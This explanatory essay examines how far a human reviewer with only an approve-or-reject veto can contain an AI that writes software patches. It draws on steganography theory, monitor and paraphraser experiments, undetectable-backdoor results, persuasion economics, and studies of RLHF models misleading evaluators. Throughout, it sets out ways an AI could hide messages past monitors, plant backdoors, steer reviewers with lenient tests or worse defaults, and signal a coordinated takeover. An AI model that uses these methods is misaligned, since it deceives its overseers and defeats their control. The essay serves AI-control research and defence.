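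The number of bits depends much more on the precision of the clock than on the length of the window. Doubling the window from 10 to 20 minutes adds only one bit. Recording times to the millisecond instead of the second adds ten, for a total of about 19 bits in the 10-minute window. If the log records only the minute, that window has ten possible times, or 3.3 bits.

Random delays make a timing channel less reliable, but they don't necessarily close it. In Lampson's last example, a program varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, so that another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. Other activity makes that signal noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can still get the message through as long as the effect isn't zero. The code lowers the transmission rate, which is little obstacle if the sender has only one important fact to report.

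The defenses slow systems down. The National Computer Security Center's guide describes "fuzzy time", in which the operating system gives programs only a randomized clock so that they can't accurately measure each other's delays. This slowed one system by 5–6%. Moskowitz and Kang describe a "pump" that passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. The pump stores each message and confirms receipt after a random delay based on the secret side's average response time. The sender still learns that the message arrived, but much less from the timing of the confirmation.

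Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, put a guaranteed limit on how much information a program can leak through the timing of its outputs. Their mitigator delays the outputs so that their timing carries no more than a chosen number of bits. A tighter limit means a slower system. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* extends this to systems that handle several types of request. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and slows later outputs when a prediction fails. Slowing every type of request after one failure keeps the leak small but can make performance bad, while slowing only the type that failed keeps performance good but lets the leak grow with the number of types.

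A company that reviews one patch a day can set fixed hours for patches to enter the queue and for verdicts to go out, but it would also have to hide the original submission times.

### When one bit is safe

Because a few bits can be enough to do damage, a company also needs to look at the two outcomes that the verdict selects between. Let *L*_A be the worst loss that could follow an approval and *L*_R the worst that could follow a rejection. Whatever the reviewer decides, and whoever is paying or deceiving them, the loss is at most

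max(*L*_A, *L*_R)

If the company can tolerate the loss from either a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, even a completely captured reviewer can't cause an intolerable one. But one bit is enough to cause ruin if either mistake would be ruinous. That mistake may be a rejection, such as rejecting a fix and leaving a security hole open.

The losses have to include whatever the AI does once it learns the verdict. Suppose an earlier patch planted a back door, and the AI is waiting for a rejection as the signal to use it. Keeping the old code is then not a safe default, because it contains the back door.

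A company that wants protection from a captured reviewer has to be able to tolerate the result of every combination of verdicts, as well as each verdict on its own. One patch might add a function that reads any file on the server, and another might add a function that sends data to an outside address. Each could have an innocent use, but together they could send out the company's signing key. Ten patches allow 1,024 sequences of approvals and rejections.

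Schroeder de Witt likewise concludes that where people can't guarantee confinement, they may have to design systems that limit the harm itself. For software, that could mean releasing each patch to a few machines first, keeping secrets off those machines, and ensuring that someone other than the AI can restore the old version. These measures reduce *L*_A without narrowing any channel.

The reviewer's job also depends on how bad the possible outcomes are. If both are tolerable, the reviewer only has to pick the better one, and the company can withstand a mistake or a bribe. But if approving a patch could be ruinous, the company's safety depends on the reviewer recognizing every ruinous patch, and limiting the verdict to one bit doesn't help with that.

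## How much hidden information an approved output can carry

The AI's choice among equally good versions of a patch can carry a message to anyone who later reads the code. Rejecting patches does little to shorten that message.

### What a veto takes away

Suppose *N* versions of a patch are equally acceptable, so choosing one of them can carry log₂ *N* bits. The reviewer can't see hidden messages and approves some fraction *a* of the versions for unrelated reasons, such as a dislike of long variable names. The AI can still choose among *a* × *N* versions, so the patch can carry

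log₂ *N* − log₂(1/*a*)

bits. Each patch in the running example has 2^1,000 versions:

| Share of versions the reviewer approves | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 993.4 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 980.1 |
| 1 in 2^990 | 990 | 10 |

To stop a 256-bit key from fitting into one patch, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than one version in 2^744.

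The formula assumes that the AI can predict which versions will pass. If it can't, and the reviewer rejects 99% of patches, most of its messages never leave the company. Each approved patch can still carry the full 1,000 bits, but if the AI submits one patch a day, it waits about 100 days for an approval, and the company waits just as long for each improvement to its software.

Ordinary text offers a similar amount of freedom. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of answers from Llama 2 7B, a small language model. Its answers averaged 783 bits over 1,274 characters for general instructions, and 521 bits over 807 characters for math problems.

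A veto removes a larger share of the hidden information an output can carry when the output is short. If a one-line fix has 1,024 equally good versions, the choice of version can carry 10 bits, and rejecting 99% of the versions reduces that to about 3.4 bits. If a task has only one acceptable answer, that answer can't carry a hidden message.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can't detect the hidden message. A reviewer who could tell which versions carry one could reject only those and close the channel. The central question in the theory of steganography is whether anyone can do this.

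### A warden who can only stop letters

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. The warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if a letter seems to contain a code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. *Provably Secure Steganography*, a 2009 paper by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, examines the conditions under which the prisoners can succeed.

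A passive warden can pass a letter or stop it, while an active warden can also change what it says. A reviewer with only a veto is a passive warden. Postal censors in the Second World War were often active wardens. According to Hopper and colleagues, they crossed out anything that looked sensitive, such as long strings of digits, and many deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random in case they carried a hidden message.

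Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how detectable a hidden message is. Let P(*x*) be the chance that an ordinary letter reads *x*, and Q(*x*) the chance that a letter with a hidden message does. The measure is the *relative entropy* between the two:

D = Σ P(*x*) log₂ [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)]

If D is 0, letters with messages follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, so the warden can only guess, however much computing power they have. If D is small, they can do only slightly better. A warden who never punishes anyone for an ordinary letter will miss at least 2^−D of the letters that carry messages, which is 93% when D is 0.1. But D adds up across independent letters, so 100 such letters bring the total to 10, and the prisoners' guaranteed chance of escaping notice falls to 1 in 1,024.

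Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) asked for less than perfect secrecy. In their definition, the prisoners succeed if no warden with realistic computing power can tell the two kinds of letter apart. They proved that this is possible under these conditions:

- **One-way functions exist.** Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.
- **Ordinary letters vary enough.** Their min-entropy must stay above some fixed level, so that the sender regularly has a plausible alternative to what they wrote.
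- **The sender can draw samples of ordinary letters**, given the correspondence so far.
- **The sender and receiver share a secret key.**

Even if the warden knows the method and the distribution of ordinary letters, and picks the secret message for a test, the warden can't detect a hidden message noticeably better than chance. The 2009 paper also proves a converse, that secure steganography is impossible without both one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary letters.

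Sampling is the hardest part for a human sender, because nobody can write the same letter from scratch a thousand times without remembering earlier attempts. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only for a perfect sampler. A language model produces all its text by sampling, so it can meet this condition much more easily than a person can.

The warden's job is also harder when the sender is an AI. A prison warden has seen plenty of innocent mail, but the company learns what an ordinary patch looks like from the AI's earlier patches, any of which could already contain hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, make the same point about the written reasoning of language models. Collecting a clean sample would require already knowing which texts were clean.

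If the prisoners can learn about ordinary letters only by sampling them, they can hide at most about log₂ *t* bits in a block of text after drawing *t* samples for that block. A million samples therefore allow about 20 bits. But a long patch contains many blocks, and a language model can compute the probabilities of its own words instead of relying on samples. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Schroeder de Witt and others that is practical to run and perfectly secure in Cachin's sense (D = 0).

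### What rewriting changes

An active warden can do far more damage to a hidden message. Let δ be the largest share of ordinary letters that the warden could turn into one and the same letter. Hopper and colleagues proved that a scheme designed to survive every warden of this strength can carry at most

log₂(1/δ)

bits per letter. They also built a scheme that comes close to this limit, so nobody can improve the bound much.

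A veto that rejects seven-eighths of the versions of a patch takes away 3 of the AI's 1,000 bits, while a warden who can turn an eighth of the versions into the same text leaves the AI only 3 bits in total. If every version can become the same text, δ is 1 and no hidden information gets through.

A reviewer who rewrites the output is no longer limited to one bit (approve or reject), so a captured reviewer could add a back door. A company could have a simple program do the rewriting instead, but then it has to trust that program not to break the software.

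For text, the usual rewriter is a second language model that paraphrases the first one's output. Roger and Greenblatt tested this defense in 2023 against the strongest hiding schemes they could build. They hid random bits in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 math problems, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and checked how many bits a decoder could recover. Some schemes could hide 30-bit messages before paraphrasing, but afterwards almost none kept more than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte.

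The paraphraser was deliberately weaker than GPT-4, which wrote many of the answers, because a weaker model is easier to trust. On the math problems, its paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. On the general instructions, a judge preferred the answers 8% less often after paraphrasing.

These measurements cover particular schemes that people designed in 2023, so a more capable AI might find a better one. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by patterns of reasoning survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by words. However, a paraphraser that knew which pattern to remove cut the share of messages recovered intact by 58 to 72 percentage points.

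Code is harder to paraphrase than prose. Roger and Greenblatt point out that checking whether two function calls can safely be swapped may require a deep understanding of the codebase. If the check is inconclusive, the rewriter has to keep the calls in their original order, along with any message that order encodes. A large prime number in cryptographic code can also carry a message, because the rewriter may be unable to replace it with another that works, even if the choice looks deliberate.

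Even if code were no harder to check than prose, at 3 bits per kilobyte a 10-kilobyte patch would carry about 30 hidden bits, so nine patches could carry a 256-bit key.

Whether such a rate is low enough depends on what the AI needs to send. In *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, a post that accompanied the paper, the two researchers suggest that developers have AIs attempt a dangerous task while communicating as little as possible, and measure how many bits they need. In their example, at most 2 bits per kilobyte survive and an AI can read only 100 kilobytes at a time, so it receives at most 200 hidden bits at once. That would rule out instructions for exploiting a complicated software bug but not a signal to act, and the researchers accept that one bit might be enough for AIs to coordinate a sudden takeover.

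*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents an active warden for everything an AI agent sends out. The software removes characters that readers can't see, puts structured data in a fixed order, standardizes word choice, and can have another model rephrase the whole message. It also reduces the detail in images and sound. Metere tested it against fifteen working schemes for hiding information and measured the mutual information between the original and recovered bits, which is how much the recovered bits reveal about the original ones.

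The result was zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, which the software can limit but can't remove without ruining the picture. A score of zero against fifteen known schemes doesn't show how much a different scheme could carry. Metere also notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish speech or music from data encoded as audible tones. The software therefore alters all audio without inspecting it for hidden data, except for files signed by a trusted producer.

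### What a passive monitor can detect

A company that can't rewrite patches might try to detect hidden messages by looking for unusual patches. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well that kind of monitoring works. In the experiment, a small language model reads reports of computer incidents and sends each one to one of 16 destinations with a short message. The reports also contain administrative details that the receiver doesn't need. The researchers built two dishonest senders that leak one bit of those details in every message.

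The first sender slightly changes how often different messages occur. It made the private bit recoverable in all 8,192 test rounds while sending 98.60% of incidents to the right place, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender. The second sender leaves those frequencies unchanged, and it leaked the bit correctly in 97.7% of rounds.

The table gives each monitor's chance of ranking a dishonest message (or a group of 16) as more suspicious than an honest one. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5.

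| Monitor | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows the first sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the first sender's method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the private bit, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only a monitor that knew the private bit could catch both senders. Pandey and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They construct an honest and a dishonest sender whose messages and results have identical distributions, although one reveals 4 bits about the private record and the other reveals 5. A monitor that doesn't know which record each message is based on can't tell the two senders apart, no matter how many messages it reads.

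They also found that a dishonest AI's leak can be harder to detect when an honest AI would give away less. In the balanced case they analyze, the first sender's leak is easier to detect if honest messages already reveal something about the private bit.

Monitoring failed, but replacing each message with one of 17 fixed strings cut the leak to at most 0.028 bits per message without changing any routing decision. There was one string for each destination and one for messages the receiver couldn't use. The 0.028-bit limit holds for any sender with the same error rate, even one that shares a secret key with the receiver. The method works because the receiver needs only the destination, so it wouldn't work for a company that needs an actual patch.

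The experiment used a small model and 64 invented records, and the researchers fully controlled the sending program. The experiment is strong evidence about what monitoring can miss, but it provides no evidence about how often real AI systems leak information this way.

### The objection that someone has to read the message

A hidden message is useless unless somebody can decode it. One might therefore argue that a gate inside the company should be able to find any message that a system outside can find.

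Some experiments support this. Anwar and colleagues compare a receiver, which may know a code, with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. They give both the same task with and without the suspicious text, and measure how much the text helps each of them. The *steganographic gap* is then

1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement)

The gap is 0 when the sentinel benefits from the text as much as the receiver does, and 1 when only the receiver benefits.

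In one test, researchers trained a model to write loan application summaries whose tone hinted at the right decision. With the summaries, the trained model and the original model both decided about 88% of cases correctly, so the trained model had no advantage in reading the hint. A gate could read the hint because it relied on an understanding of language that the two models share.

The result was different when the researchers trained a model to reason about coin flips using a private code of four codewords. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the codewords and 0.29 when it knew two. Giving a sentinel more time to think also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

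More capable models didn't always do better. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted a back door in a program. Other GPT-4.1 models were better than GPT-5 models at working out the secret input that triggers the back door. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered. A company might therefore want a sentinel from the same family as the AI it checks, even though such a model may be harder to trust.

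The objection is right about codes that a gate can work out, but it fails when the receiver has a key. In Hopper and colleagues' 2002 result, the receiver must know something the warden doesn't, but need not be cleverer. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gives methods for sending undetectable messages between parties who have never exchanged a secret. These methods rely on limits to the warden's computing power, because a warden with unlimited power could always detect the messages.

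The objection can fail even without a key. In the routing experiment, the decoder was public, so a monitor could have run it on every message. But honest messages also decode to a 0 or a 1, and a monitor that doesn't know the private bit can't tell whether the decoded bit means anything.

A gate that is as good as the receiver can still let messages through by accident. Suppose a message holds *n* bits, and that the receiver and the gate each have probability *q* of spotting it, independently. The message is useful when the receiver spots it and the gate does not, so the average amount that gets through is about

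*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

a formula from Roger and Greenblatt. With 1,000 bits and a 99% chance of spotting them, about 10 bits per output still get through. On the other hand, such a gate would catch the AI almost immediately, and the company could then shut it down. An AI that cares about being caught would have to use a less conspicuous method. In the 2023 tests, a scheme that avoided answers likely to look suspicious still got an average of 2 bits past both the paraphraser and the check.

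The best argument for the objection is practical. Two AIs have to agree on a code before they can use one, which may be difficult if they work in very different settings, as the post that accompanied the 2023 paper notes. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that strong steganography usually takes more steps of computation than a language model performs internally for each word. It isn't clear that training would ever produce the ability, though the same agenda cites experiments in which models developed ciphers spontaneously.

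An agent that can write and run programs doesn't have to do the computation internally, so this obstacle is weak for a coding AI. The objection is some reason to expect that current systems rarely hide messages well, but it isn't a guarantee.

To measure the gap for the daily patches, the company would have to try each patch on the receiver, which it can't do if the receiver is outside the company. Anwar and colleagues mostly studied a model reading its own reasoning, so the sender and receiver were the same system. They say the method can miss a message that the receiver acts on only much later, or one that helps with a task the auditor didn't think to test. A receiver that suspects it is being tested could also do badly on purpose.

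### Harm that no feasible inspection finds

An approved output may also do harm itself. Suppose one of the patches contains a small machine-learning model that flags fraudulent payments. The model performs well in every test, but it has a backdoor. Anyone who knows which slight changes to make to a fraudulent payment can keep the model from flagging it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors of this kind are impossible to detect in practice. They have two main results, which protect the backdoor against different kinds of inspection:

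- **Testing the model on chosen inputs.** A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any model, using a digital signature scheme, and no efficient series of tests will reveal it.
- **Examining the model itself.** For certain learning methods based on random features, even an inspector with the complete model and its training data can't find the backdoor. The developer can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

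Both results assume that standard cryptography is secure. The second covers a much narrower class of models, and UK AISI notes that the construction needs a network with a special mathematical structure. A reviewer who sees that structure in a patch could reject the patch for that reason alone. The theorems also concern backdoors built with cryptography, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes from backdoors planted by tampering with training data.

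It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and three other researchers published work on this in 2025. But removing it requires changing the model, which a reviewer with only a veto isn't allowed to do.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result about filters, programs that accept or reject a language model's output as a veto-only reviewer does. They show that for any language model and any prompt, another model could exist that runs about as fast and answers harmful requests with harmful outputs. No efficient filter could distinguish those outputs from the first model's answers to the original prompt, even if the filter had more computing time than the model.

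The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, meaning puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. It also assumes that harm is defined by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access. Evaluating this measure may take far longer than either of them can run.

The second assumption matters most for a human reviewer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harm is easy to recognize in an output, building a filter is trivial. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of clients. A patch that emails the signing key to a stranger is much closer to the easy case. The theorem also shows only that such a model could exist, not that any particular company's AI is one.

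Letting a filter edit prompts before they reach the model doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies where a text came from) can survive those edits, harmful instructions can survive them too.

Existing filters fail long before these theoretical limits matter. The researchers tested two filters, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,097 prompts designed to get harmful answers and on the answers from three models that other developers had altered to answer harmful questions. Of the prompts that a filter let through, between 59% and 90% produced answers that it also let through. Because the filters were so small, these figures are weak evidence of how a careful human reviewer would perform.

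Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety and that auditors need access to a model's internals. This access would give auditors more information than a veto over outputs does, but the 2022 backdoor results show that it wouldn't always be enough.

### Bounds that nobody has proved

Between the theorems about perfect concealment and the measurements of particular schemes, there is a large gap. UK AISI lists several open problems that fall into it:

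- how much information an AI could hide in natural language, in theory and in practice
- how much a paraphraser or a monitor can be guaranteed to stop
- how to turn a weak sign of steganography into solid evidence without too many false alarms
- when it is possible to defend against backdoors, and whether further training removes them
- whether someone could plant undetectable backdoors in networks without the special structure.

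Hopper and colleagues' limit of log₂(1/δ) would answer part of the second question if anyone could work out δ for a real paraphraser, which requires knowing what share of all ordinary patches the paraphraser might turn into the same one. A programmer can count the possible results for a rewriter that replaces every message with one of 17 fixed strings, but nobody knows how to do the calculation for a language model that rewrites code.

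## How an AI can steer a single yes-or-no decision

An AI can steer a reviewer toward releasing a patch without hiding anything in it or lying about it. It can do this by influencing what evidence the reviewer sees and what alternatives the reviewer has. Economists have worked out how much each kind of influence can change the decision of someone who reasons perfectly, so their results apply even when nobody has deceived the reviewer.

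### Choosing the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order but must report every result truthfully, and the judge knows all this. The prosecutor can still choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

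The same arithmetic applies to patches. Suppose 30 of every 100 patches are good, and the reviewer approves a patch if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no other evidence, the reviewer would reject them all. The AI chooses a test to run on every patch, and the reviewer sees each result and knows how strict the test is.

With a perfect test, the reviewer would approve the 30 good patches. The AI can get more patches approved with a lenient test that passes all the good patches and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A patch that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be good, so the reviewer approves all 60.

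| Test | Approved | Bad patches approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The AI's best choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The reviewer in the last row reasons correctly. They know that the test is lenient and that the AI picked it to win approvals, and approving a patch that passes is still as likely to be right as rejecting it. But they decide correctly only 70 times out of 100, the same as if they had rejected every patch unread.

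The general limit follows from a short argument. Let μ be the share of patches that are good (the "prior") and *t* the probability at which the reviewer starts to approve (the "threshold"). If the reviewer approves a share *a* of all patches, at least *t* × *a* of all patches must be both good and approved. Only a share μ is good, so *t* × *a* ≤ μ, and the most the AI can get approved is

*a* = μ / *t*

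when μ is below *t*. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If μ is already at or above *t*, the reviewer approves everything without any evidence. A company whose patches are 97% good is in that position if its reviewer's threshold is 50%, and the AI then has no need to persuade anyone.

A stricter reviewer lets fewer bad patches through. If the reviewer approves only patches that are at least 90% likely to be good, the AI can get at most 33.3 patches in 100 approved, of which 3.3 are bad. That threshold makes sense if the harm from a bad patch is nine times the benefit of a good one. But the harm from the 3.3 bad patches then cancels the benefit of the 30 good ones, so the reviewer still gains nothing on average from reading the test results.

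Shortening the AI's report to one bit, "approve" or "reject", doesn't stop the AI from steering the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can always do as well with only a recommendation as with a longer report, as long as the receiver knows the rule that determines the recommendation.

A yes-or-no verdict makes this kind of persuasion easier. Whatever test the AI picks, a rational reviewer's estimates have to average out to the true share of good patches, so a test that raises the estimate for some patches must lower it for others. But lowering the estimate for a patch from 30% to 0 doesn't hurt the AI, because the reviewer would have rejected that patch anyway.

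Suppose the reviewer could instead release each patch to a share of the company's machines equal to the probability that the patch is good. If 30% of patches are good, the average release would be 30% under every possible test, so the AI would gain nothing by choosing a lenient one. Bad patches would still reach some machines. But a reviewer who can choose any whole percentage from 0 to 100 can send up to 6.7 bits per patch, instead of the 1 bit a yes-or-no decision allows. Limiting the reviewer to yes or no therefore reduces how much a captured reviewer can communicate, but gives the AI more room to steer an honest one.

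All of this assumes that the sender is *committed* to its reporting rule, meaning that it chooses the test before it knows the result and can't conceal or alter the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation for clinical trials that researchers must register in advance, and for free trials of software, where the customer sees the result directly. It also fits a set of tests that runs automatically on every patch.

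The assumption doesn't fit an explanation that the AI writes freely. If the AI can write "this patch is safe" about every patch, the words carry no information, and a rational reviewer who starts out 30% confident that a patch is safe will approve nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as one who communicates in any other way. So the approval rate in this example can't exceed 60%, whatever form the AI's report takes.

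This limit holds only if the reviewer knows both how many patches are good and how strict the test is. A reviewer who mistakes a lenient test for a perfect one will approve whatever passes, so the AI can get any patch approved by choosing a test that everything passes.

### Choosing the alternatives

The reviewer may also understand a patch completely and still have little power over it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who propose a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. The officials want to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance.

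Suppose that software patches differ only in how much of the company's network they let the software use. On a scale of network access, the reviewer's ideal is 0 and the AI's ideal is 10. Negative numbers mean too little access for the software to work properly. The reviewer approves any patch that is no further from 0 than the default is.

| Default | Patches the reviewer will approve | The AI proposes |
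|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | 0 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 |
| −10 | −10 to 10 | 10 |

With a default of −4, the AI proposes 4 and the reviewer approves it, though rejecting it would leave them equally well off. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people approve when they are indifferent. If the reviewer rejected ties, the AI would propose 3.99.) With a default of −10, the AI gets exactly what it wants. The reviewer would prefer a patch at 0 in every row, but nobody has proposed one, and a veto doesn't let the reviewer request one.

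The worse the default, then, the more the AI can get. Romer and Rosenthal describe a "seemingly perverse" result of this, which is that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them. A guaranteed minimum budget makes it less painful to reject an inflated one. A company could likewise let small, standard security fixes go in without review. If that moved the default from −10 to −4, the AI's best proposal would fall from 10 to 4. The company would give up its veto over those fixes, but its veto over the remaining patches would become more useful.

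Defaults often come about by accident. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Districts with similar needs could therefore have very different fallback budgets, and voters in districts that had spent little in 1916 were in a weaker position to refuse a proposed budget.

Romer and Rosenthal's model makes two assumptions that matter for AI: the proposer can't change the default, and it knows exactly what the voters will accept. An AI that maintains software has written much of the code that stays in place after a rejection, so it could make the default worse over time, for example if its earlier patches need constant repair. A new AI would also have to learn what its reviewer will accept from the reviewer's verdicts. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) later considered officials who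 can exploit a sequence of votes, much as an AI might resubmit a rejected patch in a different form.

Together with the persuasion result, this shows that a veto guarantees only that reviewers never have to accept something they judge worse than the default. But the AI can often offer them something they judge no better than the default and keep the rest of the benefit for itself.

The word "judge" is also important. If the AI can change the reviewer's opinion of a patch, even that guarantee fails.

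### Changing the reviewer's mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

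The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

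In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect a company reviewing patches, because a reviewer who is only briefly persuaded can still approve a patch that runs for years.

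An AI seems to be far less persuasive when it has to slip its arguments into other work than when it argues openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which shifted their opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their opinion by 21 points.

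Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people pay attention to its arguments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the real world. A reviewer is less protected because their job is to read what the AI submits, so an argument for approving a patch gets at least some of the attention that a political argument has to compete for.

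A strict veto removes conversation as a source of persuasive power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that dialogue with an AI was more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. A reviewer who can read an AI's explanation but not reply to it is like someone reading the fixed message, so by those figures they would avoid about a third of the dialogue's persuasive effect.

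Requiring the AI to be accurate would help too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but they were much less able to mislead people when the researchers told them to give only accurate information.

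Someone other than the listener would have to enforce such a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had made things up. The rule also wouldn't stop the lenient test, because every result the AI reports there is true.

#### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

An older experiment is closer to code review than research on political opinions is, because participants had to decide whether an AI's work was correct. Developers often train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches models to make their work look correct when it isn't.

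In one study, researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether to believe it. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

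| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A reward model is a program that stands in for human judges during training. The trained models were hardly more accurate than before. On the story questions, they had become better at choosing misleading quotations or inventing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the students wrote. During training, the researchers had rewarded the model for any program that passed two very simple tests. As in the persuasion example, the model in effect learned to satisfy a lenient test, but here the students didn't know how lenient their own tests were.

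The student evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 and writing slightly more tests.

It is unclear how much this tells us about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the original researchers had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories. A model trained under these conditions learns to sound convincing because it can't learn to answer correctly.

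Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards by giving worse answers. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that the setup had also cut off around a third of the programming problems.

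The criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models. It does less to weaken the finding that people who were trying to be accurate approved far more of the wrong outputs, because that finding doesn't depend on why the models wrote as they did. An AI that set out to win approval might deliberately produce the same effect, and current models are far more capable than the ones in this experiment.

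#### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tested a trained reviewer who knows the product, understands that the AI may be working against them, and can only approve or reject. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might try to influence the people who audit it, but their participants were members of the public discussing policy. Wen and colleagues asked for something close to a verdict, counting any confidence above 50% as approval, but their evaluators had only minutes, and no real product depended on the answer.

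A shift in opinion is also hard to convert into a number of wrong verdicts. Suppose an AI could raise a reviewer's confidence in any patch by 5 percentage points. A reviewer who approves patches at 50% would then approve one they had rated at 46%, but still reject one they had rated at 20%. The harm depends on how many bad patches fall just below the threshold, and an AI that chooses what to submit can increase that number. Expertise and the ability to run the code probably help a reviewer, while routine and inattention would make wrong verdicts more likely.

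### Giving the reviewer less to read

If reading AI output exposes a reviewer to manipulation, one remedy is to give them less to read. The evidence from persuasion experiments is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write at human length and speed, which shortened its messages from 294 words to 55 and slowed its replies from under a second to about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead over debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the study's conditions that number strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was.

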